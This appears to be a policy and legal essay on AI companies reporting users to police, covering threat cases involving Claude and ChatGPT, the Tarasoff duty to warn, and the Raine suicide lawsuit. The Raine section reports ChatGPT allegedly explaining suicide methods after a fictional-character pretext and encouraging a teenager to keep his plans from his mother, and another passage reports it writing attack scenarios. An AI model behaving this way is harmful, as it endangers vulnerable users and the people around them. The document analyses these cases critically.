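The prosecution can therefore argue that, although Claude isn't a person, the woman transmitted her words to a company whose human reviewers could read them in some circumstances, and did. The statute doesn't require her to have wanted anyone at the sheriff's office to see the message, or anyone there to have felt afraid.

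The defence can reply that this reading is far too broad. Staff at email and cloud companies can sometimes open a user's unsent drafts and private notes. If "may be viewed" includes that possibility, an angry sentence in a notes app is a felony, while the same sentence in a paper notebook is not. Legislators who wanted to catch threats on social media probably didn't mean to criminalise diaries based on where people store them.

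Free speech law gives her another argument. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that to punish a threat, the state must show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning she consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take her words as threatening violence. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that she was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. If she believed nobody would see them, it is hard to say she consciously disregarded the risk that readers would feel threatened. Prosecutors could point to Anthropic's privacy policy, which says the company may share data with the police to prevent serious harm, but a policy she may never have read is weak evidence of what she was thinking. They might do better with "last chance", which could be an ultimatum to someone, though a diarist could also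 write those words about herself.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read retained chats. If that rule covered her conversation, a human could view her message largely because monitoring software had flagged it as threatening. The safety check would then have helped create the crime by giving the message a reader. A user who types something frightening is more likely to have a reader, and so to have broken the law, than one who types something mild.

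Zhou's plea left this question unanswered, and his texts to the woman could have supported a threats charge without the chats. California's criminal threats law is narrower than Florida's because it requires the speaker to intend the words to be taken as a threat and the target to suffer sustained and reasonable fear. That may help explain why the San Francisco man faced no charge for a joke that would have put him at greater legal risk in Florida.

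A provider deciding whether to report a user wants to know whether somebody is in danger, while a prosecutor deciding whether to charge the user has to show that the words were a criminal threat. Words can be a criminal threat even if the writer would never have hurt anyone. Van Rootselaar, on the other hand, was dangerous, but her June chats might not have supported a charge.

Deputies had good reason to go to the woman's house because, as people who favour prosecution can argue, they can't wait to find out whether someone with a new gun means it. That doesn't mean the state has to charge her. Florida police can ask a judge for a risk protection order, a civil order that takes away a dangerous person's guns for up to a year. If she had a gun, such an order would have removed it without treating her diary as a felony. If she had none, the deputies would have learned that the danger was much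 smaller than it looked.

### When the provider is the target

In the San Francisco case, Anthropic was the alleged victim, the only party that had seen the evidence, and the one that decided how serious the threat was.

Companies face real danger. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Brinsa cites, guards at Anthropic's offices stopped a man in the lobby a few days after the San Francisco messages. He had told them that someone would kill one of the company's executives. A shopkeeper who gets a death threat may call the police, and it would be strange to deny an AI company the same right. In one respect, its case is stronger than the sheriff's. A person who types a threat against Anthropic into Claude sends it to the company he is threatening, while the Lee County woman's message reached the sheriff's office only because Anthropic passed it on.

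But the shopkeeper would normally show the police the letter. He also doesn't run a service where huge numbers of people type whatever comes into their heads, including insults aimed at the service itself. A case from South Korea shows how that can go wrong. On 24 November, a man in his 40s who disliked one of Claude's answers wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives as freight. Kim (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* that the company immediately gave the message and his user information to the FBI, which alerted the Korean police. They traced him through his internet address to a flat in Namyangju, near Seoul.

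Officers arrived on 2 December, eight days after the message, with a special operations unit on standby. They found no explosives. The man said he had been angry and was swearing at the chatbot as a joke, and the police closed the case on the spot. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) calls this a visit, while *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (New Vision, 2026) calls it a raid.

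Anthropic could hardly have known that he was harmless, and a threat to post a bomb is serious if it is real. Still, he was shouting at a product that had annoyed him, and the company that makes the product is badly placed to judge such outbursts calmly, especially while its own staff are frightened. One test is whether Anthropic would have called the police over the same message if the target had been a bakery. Outsiders can't apply that test because Anthropic doesn't publish the cases it decides not to refer. Two of the three referrals described here concerned threats against Anthropic itself, but three cases are too few to show bias, and threats against an AI company probably attract more press than threats against a bakery.

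Anthropic's security team also keeps its own records on people who worry it. Boguslaw quotes the company's statement to the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". The Journal reported that the team was already tracking several people involved in incidents it reported to the police. Boguslaw argues that the company also monitors activists who oppose AI development. He cites job advertisements and a podcast interview in which security staff described using advance notice of a protest to reroute an executive. Anthropic did not answer his request for comment.

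None of this shows that Claude conversations feed those records. If they did, a critic's rant to Claude could end up in the same file as their attendance at a protest, and the company they were criticising would decide what it meant. Anthropic could reduce the risk by keeping its security team out of user conversations unless reviewers find a specific threat. It could also let someone outside the company decide about threats against Anthropic.

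The Lee County case has a similar problem on the government's side. The sheriff's office was the target of the alleged threat, but its own deputies made the arrest and its own intelligence detective took over the investigation. Florida could have asked another agency to handle the case, as it did when the state police investigated the letters to the Miami-Dade employee.

### What OpenAI's 200 referrals leave out

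On 30 October OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. None of the three cases is in that total, because the Zhou referral came in May and the other two were Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not break the figure down by place or outcome, give a figure for any earlier quarter, or offer a way to check it. OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference.

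More than 200 referrals in three months is a little over two a day, or roughly one for every four million users, assuming 800 million users. OpenAI says its current criteria would have caught Van Rootselaar's first account. If its reviewers apply those criteria consistently, they find hundreds of accounts each quarter that are at least as alarming as hers, not tens of thousands. Police forces around the world could properly check on hundreds of people a quarter. The total doesn't include dangerous users whom the software never flagged.

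It also can't show what share of the 200 or so users were planning violence. The public can't estimate that share from news stories either, because they cover arrests but usually not police visits that find nothing.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It says the report will explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to safety problems, and will include anonymised examples and unspecified "relevant data". The most useful data would be the number of conversations that reached human reviewers, how long each referral took, how much of the chat the police received and what they found. OpenAI is also letting ChatGPT end chats that fixate on violence, and may pause the accounts of people who keep returning to the subject. It should count those cases too, to show how often it tried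 something milder first.

OpenAI may not know what the police found, because officers have no general duty to tell it. If it counts arrests instead, the report will make the company look better than it should. In a case like Lee County's, the arrest is based on the same message that led to the referral, so the arrest would count as a success even if the woman had no gun and was never going to hurt anyone.

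## Tarasoff and the duty to warn

No law clearly obliged OpenAI or Anthropic to report any of these users. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want a court to find that OpenAI had a duty to do so, which they compare to the one California places on psychotherapists. A duty to warn is a legal duty to protect or alert someone whom a patient, client or user seriously threatens. It goes back to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In that case, as at OpenAI, staff recognised a danger and their superiors overruled them.

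### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, agreed with two colleagues that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter Moore had sent them, ordered staff to destroy the copies and the therapy notes, and stopped any further attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

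The court had to decide only whether these allegations by the parents could support a lawsuit, and it held that they could. If a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The parents could not sue the police, who had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff.

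The therapists in *Tarasoff* had told the police, but the victim was still killed. People have mostly argued about whether OpenAI should also have called the police. Under *Tarasoff*, a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect the victim, and calling the police may not be enough. Justice Mosk doubted that the law should require more than that call, but left the question for trial.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". It also pointed out that a warning, unlike confinement, doesn't take away the patient's liberty. That reasoning fits a phone call to Tarasoff's parents much better than a report to the police that leads to a felony charge, as in Lee County.

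### The dissent, and how California narrowed the duty

In his dissent, Justice Clark predicted that the new duty would increase violence. Some potentially violent people would avoid treatment if they knew a therapist might report them, and others would come but hide their worst thoughts. Patients whose therapists had reported them would stop trusting the therapists, and the treatment would no longer help. Clark also expected therapists to protect themselves from lawsuits by issuing far too many warnings or confining far too many patients. He cited an estimate that hospitals already locked up as many as twenty harmless people for each one who would commit a violent act.

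Mosk's objection was narrower. He agreed the parents could sue, but only because these therapists had allegedly predicted that Poddar would kill. He wrote that holding therapists liable for violence they had failed to predict would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

California's legislature later moved towards Mosk's position. The California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)- Persons of Unsound Mind* (2012) describes the 1985 statute, under which a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is protected from a lawsuit. In 2006 lawmakers implied that other reasonable steps could also be enough, and in 2012 they renamed the "duty to warn and protect" a "duty to protect" without changing its substance.

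Anat Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) counts 29 states that impose some version of the duty, 17 that permit therapists to disclose threats but don't require it, and four that have done neither. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* reviewed 70 appellate cases from 1985 to 2006 and found that plaintiffs won only six.

### Did the duty save lives?

Clark's prediction is testable because states adopted the duty at different times and some never did. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates before and after the change and found that mandatory duties raised them by 5%, or 0.4 killings per 100,000 people a year. The method compares each state with its own past while allowing for national trends and for factors such as unemployment, police spending and alcohol taxes. *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011) explains it in detail.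 As a check, Edwards looked at other crimes that a rule about therapists should not affect, such as car theft and robbery, and found no effect.

If the result is right, the majority was badly wrong, but there are several reasons to doubt the result. An early draft of the study gave an estimate nearly twice as high, which Behar (2010) reported in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*. About half the states had adopted some form of the duty by 1986, just as crack cocaine was spreading. Edwards acknowledges that good national data on crack use are scarce, and for the years before 1993 the study uses drug-related deaths as a substitute.

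The effect also looks too big. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, a 5% rise in all homicides means that killings by patients, and by people who would have been patients without the law, rose by about half. A rule that most patients never encounter seems unlikely to have caused such a large increase.

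A companion study, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013), found about 9% more suicides among teenagers in states with these laws and no change among adults. Adults confide in therapists too, so the lack of change among them makes it less likely that lost confidentiality explains the rise among teenagers.

Surveys of therapists offer more direct evidence that patients became guarded. Edwards cites a 1978 survey in which a quarter of therapists said patients were more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and a 1993 survey in which 60% said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards warns that therapists had a motive to exaggerate because they wanted to be rid of the liability. Together, this research gives some support to Clark's mechanism, but it does not show that the duty caused deaths, and it gives no support to the idea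 that the duty saved lives.

The worry applies only partly to AI assistants. Clark assumed that treatment helps, so driving people away from it does harm. Similarly, someone who stops confiding in an assistant that was steering them towards help loses something. But Van Rootselaar would have lost much less by no longer confiding in ChatGPT, which reportedly wrote attack scenarios for her.

### Does the duty reach a provider?

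Normally nobody has a legal duty to control another person or to warn people that person might hurt. *Tarasoff* made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with a patient. Earlier courts had used similar reasoning to make doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. A provider's relationship with its users is much weaker, since it hasn't examined them or agreed to treat them. If having an account were enough to create a special relationship, OpenAI would have one with more than 800 million people. The court's ruling on the police in *Tarasoff* also helps OpenAI. It found no special relationship even though the officers knew about the threat and briefly had Poddar in custody.

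But the same court wrote that legal duties "are not discoverable facts of nature". It treated them as policy conclusions that depend on factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the defendant's conduct was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. A court that followed this approach could decide that a user who talks to an assistant every night about killing people has a close enough relationship with the company that reads the flagged chats to create a duty to warn.

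The standard of professional skill is a harder obstacle for plaintiffs. The court expected therapists to judge danger with the ordinary skill of their profession, but did not require them to be right. There is no comparable profession of chat reviewers, so a jury would have no established standard to apply. A reviewer also can't interview the user, as Moore could interview Poddar. Mosk's rule would avoid the problem, because liability would depend only on whether the defendant actually predicted violence. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that two OpenAI employees did predict it and that company leaders overruled them. In *Tarasoff*, the court let the parents sue both Moore and the superior who overruled him.

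The therapists in *Tarasoff* were immune from suit for failing to confine Poddar, but they could still be sued for failing to warn. That weakens an argument OpenAI can make, that it had no control over Van Rootselaar beyond her account and could not hold her for observation or take away her guns. A provider can make a phone call as easily as a psychologist can. It also has far more control than any therapist over one part of the danger, what its own product says to the user.

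The recent cases differ most clearly in foreseeability. Zhou wrote about killing a particular woman, so his chats would meet even California's narrowed test. The Lee County woman named an office full of people, who might count as identifiable. Van Rootselaar's June chats reportedly named nobody. A California therapist who heard the same things from a patient would probably owe the victims no duty under the statute, so the plaintiffs are asking the court to require more of a software company than the state requires of therapists.

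However, OpenAI may not be able to use that statute, because it limits the liability of psychotherapists and OpenAI has told the court that it isn't one. If the court created a duty for providers, it would have to decide whether to adopt that limit or start from the broader 1976 rule, under which a defendant can be liable for a danger it should have recognised.

Plaintiffs may be able to make their case without comparing OpenAI to a therapist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that *Tarasoff* is unusual because the therapist did nothing to contribute to the harm. Tort law has long required people to take reasonable care when their own actions, such as lending a car to a dangerous driver, might help someone do damage. If ChatGPT really advised Van Rootselaar on improving an ammunition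 device, the families can argue that OpenAI contributed to the attack. Their strongest claims may therefore concern ChatGPT's answers.

### The case for a narrow duty

Lior (2026), who teaches law at Drexel University, argues for extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies within tight limits. Under this proposal, the duty would begin only after an AI system had flagged a user's behaviour and humans had reviewed it, and it could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. The company might meet the duty by restricting the account or, in extreme cases, by alerting the authorities or an emergency contact. This approach would let courts ask whether the company knew someone was in danger and did enough about it, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

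Lior argues in part that the duty to warn fits AI companies better than therapists, because online services promise much less confidentiality and so a warning breaches less of it. This is right as a point about legal duties, but it doesn't answer Clark's concern about what people would stop saying. A user who treats an assistant as a diary can feel just as betrayed by a report even if the company never promised secrecy.

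The trigger also has a gap. Lior illustrates the need for the duty with *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit by a father whose son died by suicide after long conversations with Google's assistant, Gemini. According to the complaint, the son's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks and never restricted. If no employee read any of those flags, the duty would not have begun. A company could therefore limit its obligations by letting software flag and ban people without human review, which would also produce more mistaken bans. Lior foresees that an overbroad duty might tempt companies to stop monitoring, but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. Courts would find it hard, though, to tell deliberate ignorance from an ordinary decision to hire fewer reviewers.

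Opponents worry about how far a duty to warn would extend. The Volokh Conspiracy post asks whether a car would have to report a driver who seems drunk, or a voice assistant a user whose questions sound sinister. Judges might create such duties unintentionally by applying existing negligence rules to products that can now observe their owners. The post suggests that legislatures or courts may need to step in to prevent this. A duty limited to threats that a human has already read is narrower, but lawsuits over missed warnings would push companies toward broader reporting.

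### What US law permits and requires

For now, federal law mostly permits emergency disclosure rather than requiring it. The Stored Communications Act generally bans providers from disclosing what customers write, but section 2702(b)(8) of title 18 of the US Code makes an exception for emergencies.

This exception applies only when the danger amounts to an emergency, so OpenAI would have a doubtful legal basis for handing over chats like Van Rootselaar's from June, eight months before the attack. It also covers disclosure only to governments, so it doesn't authorise a provider to show the messages to the person they threaten, which is the kind of warning Tarasoff's parents said their daughter should have had. In Zhou's case, deputies checked on the woman.

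Cheon and colleagues list other exceptions, including one for protecting the provider's own rights or property, which doesn't require an emergency. If that exception covers a threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, the company can legally report threats against itself more freely than threats against anyone else.

All this assumes that the act applies to chatbots, and Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it does. Congress passed the act in 1986 to deal with services such as email, which carry messages between people, whereas an assistant writes half of the conversation itself. For providers that want to report users, a ruling that the act doesn't apply would remove the federal prohibition along with its exceptions, leaving them bound mainly by their own privacy policies and whatever other privacy laws apply.

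Providers do have to report child sexual abuse material under section 2258A, however remote any further danger may be. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That is roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of the police referrals it announced for July to September. The legal duty explains only some of the gap. An abusive image is already evidence of a crime, and software can match it against known files, while a violent message requires someone to judge what its author will do. Even so, Cheon and colleagues cite research that found poor-quality reports and overloaded police in the child abuse reporting system. A similar mandate for threats would probably produce worse reports, since companies would have a strong reason to report doubtful cases.

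The law requires companies to report this material but does not require them to search for it. De Mello Barreto (2025) explains in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that this is largely why the law has survived in court. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by a company that scans its own service by choice. If Congress ordered providers to scan every chat for threats, a court might treat the scan as a government search. Requiring only reporting avoids this problem but gives companies a reason not to look. They could avoid seeing chats by encrypting them or running the model on the user's own device.

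### Safeguards for a reporting law

De Mello Barreto's own proposal concerns catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to design a virus or attack a power grid. It suggests several safeguards for a law that made companies monitor for such misuse:

- Automated systems would scan only for indicators defined in advance.
- Companies could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk.
- They would have to delete the collected data after a set time unless a warrant preserved it.
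- Police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of something else.
- Independent boards would check whether the monitoring was spreading to new purposes.
- Users could sue over improper access or sharing.

The limit on police use would make the most difference to the people in the earlier cases. If a law on personal threats also let police use a reported chat only to prevent violence, deputies could still have gone to the Lee County woman's home, but prosecutors could not have based a felony charge on the chat. People who want to punish threats will find this too generous, but it would let a provider report an ambiguous message without deciding whether its author deserves to face prison.

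The deletion rule would be harder to apply to personal threats, because the danger in someone's violent talk may show only over many months, whereas a request for help designing a virus is alarming when it arrives. Deleting old flags would protect people who were once angry, but it would also erase the history that makes a later message more worrying.

De Mello Barreto also calls for a central reporting system to alert other developers when a company bans a user, because the user can move to another company's model. This seems sensible in its original setting, where the users are trying to make a pathogen, but it carries more risk when applied to users who write about violence. It would turn one company's judgement into a risk profile that follows a person from service to service, even if that company misjudged them.

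### Canada's Bill C-34

DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes a bill that the federal government introduced on 10 June, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. Most of the attention has gone to its temporary ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the bill would also forbid chatbots from posing as humans and require their providers to intervene in crises.

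The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill would require providers to act "responsibly", reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content, and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. The article mentions no duty to call the police, and a protocol for violence could mean anything from ending the chat to making a referral. The duty to reduce harmful content may matter more for a case like Van Rootselaar's, because it would apply to the attack scenarios ChatGPT reportedly wrote for her whether or not anyone at OpenAI judged her dangerous.

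Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* notes that future regulations will largely determine which services the bill covers. If those regulations leave out general assistants such as ChatGPT, the bill won't cover the product that prompted much of the demand for it.

In June, British Columbia welcomed the bill but saw shortfalls in it, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, Sharma called for criminal liability. Such liability would give companies a far stronger reason than a regulator's fine to report doubtful cases, and it would most affect the decisions reviewers are least sure about.

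Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* was at second reading in the House of Commons in late August, where members debate a bill in principle, according to Parliament's page on the bill. The new regulator would take about 18 months to set up after the bill passes, so even if Parliament passed it by the end of 2026, the regulator would not be ready until mid-2028. Until then, Canadian users would depend on the thresholds companies set for themselves.

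## The Raine case and the handling of suicide risk

In *Tarasoff*, a warning could have reached someone who did not know she was in danger, whereas a user who writes about killing himself already knows about the risk. The AI provider can avoid making things worse, urge him to get help, or tell someone else, possibly against his wishes. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old boy, may help settle which of these duties a provider has to its users.

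### What the monitoring allegedly detected

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. Within months he was confiding in it about anxiety and suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August.

Most of the public detail comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, wrote to win the case. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image Adam sent, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The scores measure the software's confidence that a message contains such content, not the chance that its author will die. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory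 feature had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the assistant his "primary lifeline". In his last three weeks he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts.

On his last night, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations. Software that assessed the image alone scored it 0% for self-harm risk, but anyone who had read the previous month of messages would have understood the danger at once.

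According to the lawyers, OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Adam's conversations, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted books. In describing the monitoring, the lawyers don't mention any employee who read the flagged messages. If nobody did, Adam lost privacy without being any safer, because OpenAI kept a detailed record of his decline and did nothing with it.

It is less clear when the scores were produced. The lawyers say the software tracked Adam in real time. But OpenAI also offers a moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could have produced at least some of the scores later by running his messages through it. Scores produced later would still show what OpenAI could have detected, but they wouldn't establish what it knew at the time.

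### What ChatGPT wrote to him

Adam wrote openly about suicide, so the danger was not hard to detect. The complaint describes ChatGPT repeatedly suggesting help and then continuing to discuss methods. It resisted one request but answered after Adam said he was building a character. ChatGPT had itself mentioned fiction as a possible reason for asking.

In March, Adam tried to let his mother see a sign of a suicide attempt, but she didn't comment on it. A few days later, after he described a difficult talk with her, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. When he then wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out.

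Privacy is normally a good reason not to tell a parent what a teenager has confided, but it was a weak one here because Adam wanted someone at home to notice. A reviewer who read the flagged exchanges would also have learned that he wanted this.

The Raine family's lawyers blame changes in OpenAI's guidelines. Until May 2024, these called for ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content outright. The new version called for it to give users a space to feel "heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. The lawyers say OpenAI made the change to keep people using the product. A kinder explanation is that a person who admits to wanting to die and gets "I can't answer that" may not try telling anyone else. Staying in the conversation is easy to defend, but an assistant can do that without explaining methods or encouraging secrecy.

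Single-message tests may have hidden the problem. The lawyers cite OpenAI figures showing that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers sent one message, but 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of messages. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), explaining that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages.

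### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it. The family's complaint supports this, quoting him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds OpenAI's claim that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

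These facts make it harder to prove that Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently, but they don't excuse its answers, because a long history of suicidal thoughts is a reason for more care. The figure of 100 also helps the family's case, because it suggests that ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times.

According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*, OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. This is the weakest part of the defence. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it plainly foresaw that people would ask for them.

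The case is now part of a coordinated group, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the San Francisco Superior Court will handle pretrial work for all of them. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

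The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, so OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If it wins that argument, the families will have to rely on claims such as negligence.

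The newest suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Alerting emergency services would have been much harder than responding differently or ending the conversation, because OpenAI would have had to locate Mathias in Rabieh and persuade the Lebanese authorities to act.

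### More than a million users a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Among 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can alter the figure a lot. It also said that its software can't find a useful share of the real cases without some false positives.

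ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share in the October estimate stayed the same, it would correspond to about 1.35 million people. The share may have changed, but *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) still cited the October estimate in November 2026.

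Only a tiny minority of these people will die by suicide soon afterwards. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reports a guess by Altman that as many as 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT and then kill themselves. That is about one in 800 of the 1.2 million. Both numbers are rough, but they show why a provider can't treat every such conversation as a case for the police. If OpenAI did, its reported total of just over 200 police referrals in a quarter would rise to more than 15 million.

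Many of these users may also benefit from the conversation. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide. People can misjudge what helped or hurt them, but the survey suggests that scaring users away would deprive some of them of help.

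### Why OpenAI did not call the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy given the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

Privacy can't be the whole explanation, because a conversation about killing somebody else is just as private, and OpenAI does refer those. The two cases differ in who is at risk. Most people accept that a user's privacy should give way when someone else may die. If only the user is in danger, a police visit is certain to intrude on their privacy and may not save them. When a user threatens both themselves and someone else, as Darren Zhou did when he wrote about shooting his former girlfriend and then himself, the danger to the other person is enough for a referral.

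For adults, the policy appears unchanged. In April 2026 OpenAI described notifying the police only about risks to others. In the most serious self-harm cases, ChatGPT tells users to seek emergency help themselves. But OpenAI did not repeat its August 2025 statement that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, and the word "currently" allowed for a later change.

OpenAI's policy for teenagers is less clear. Altman said in September 2025 that it would be "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a suicidal minor if OpenAI could not reach the parents, though he had not made a final decision. The following month, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) described sharing only the information that "parents or emergency responders" would need to protect a teenager. That wording seems to allow a call to emergency services, but it doesn't specify when OpenAI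 would make one or whether the police might come, so a teenager deciding what to tell ChatGPT can't predict from these statements how OpenAI would respond.

### Helplines, parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI mainly relies on crisis resources and contact alerts. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the newest kind of alert. In July 2026, OpenAI added an update on violence to *Presentem el control parental* (2025), the Catalan version of its page on parental controls.

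| Response | Trigger | Who reviews the case | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The user expresses suicidal intent | Nobody; ChatGPT responds directly | Nobody else |
| Parental alert for self-harm | Possible signs of serious self-harm in a linked teenager's account | Software, then trained staff | The parent |
| Parental alert for violence | OpenAI bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity | Staff who assess flagged accounts | The parent |
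| Trusted Contact | An adult who has opted in discusses self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern | Software, then a small trained team | One adult the user chose |

ChatGPT directs Americans to 988, the national crisis line, and people in Britain to Samaritans. But the user has to act on the suggestion, and Adam Raine reportedly received more than 100 of them. A user who calls reaches someone who can ask questions, and OpenAI tells users they needn't give a crisis line their name. Some lines make exceptions to confidentiality when a caller is in immediate danger, but the listener will try to work with the caller before involving emergency services. A trained person talking with the caller therefore makes that decision, rather than someone reading a log.

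Parental alerts began in September 2025, five months after Adam died. An alert in March might have told his mother what he was trying to show her. But parents can link an account only with the teenager's permission, so a teenager determined to hide can refuse. Parents also need a reason to set up the alerts. Mathias Habib's father said the family felt their son was "totally safe" and never worried about ChatGPT.

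The July 2026 extension covers bans for violent activity. OpenAI says it doesn't intend these alerts to apply to fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* presents the change as a way to tell parents that something serious has happened and to encourage offline conversations and support.

Jesse Van Rootselaar was 17 or 18 when OpenAI banned her. Her mother might have learned about the ban in June if such alerts had existed and if Jesse had been young enough and had linked her account to her mother's. Parents can lock up guns, and they know far more than a reviewer about whether to worry. They can also be in danger themselves, as her mother was.

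Trusted Contact gives adults more control. A user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. If the reviewers agree with the software, OpenAI sends the contact a short message, without the chat itself, saying that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asking them to check in. Because the user agreed to this in advance, an alert is much less of a betrayal than an unexpected call to a relative.

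The same features limit what it can do. It doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate or who never open the settings. A contact who receives so little detail may not realise how urgent the situation is. OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour, which is slow for an emergency. Adam's last exchanges took place at about half past four in the morning, so even if reviewers had needed only a few minutes, a contact might not have seen a text message until they woke up.

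### Police visits and forced treatment

A welfare check is a visit, often by the police, to see whether someone is safe. Police work through the night, can sometimes enter a locked home and can get a person to hospital. For someone who has already taken an overdose, emailing a friend is much less useful. Two weeks before he died, Adam told ChatGPT that he had taken an overdose. According to the complaint, ChatGPT warned him of the danger and suggested medical attention. Calling an ambulance in such a case requires little prediction, because the user has reported an overdose that may already be killing them.

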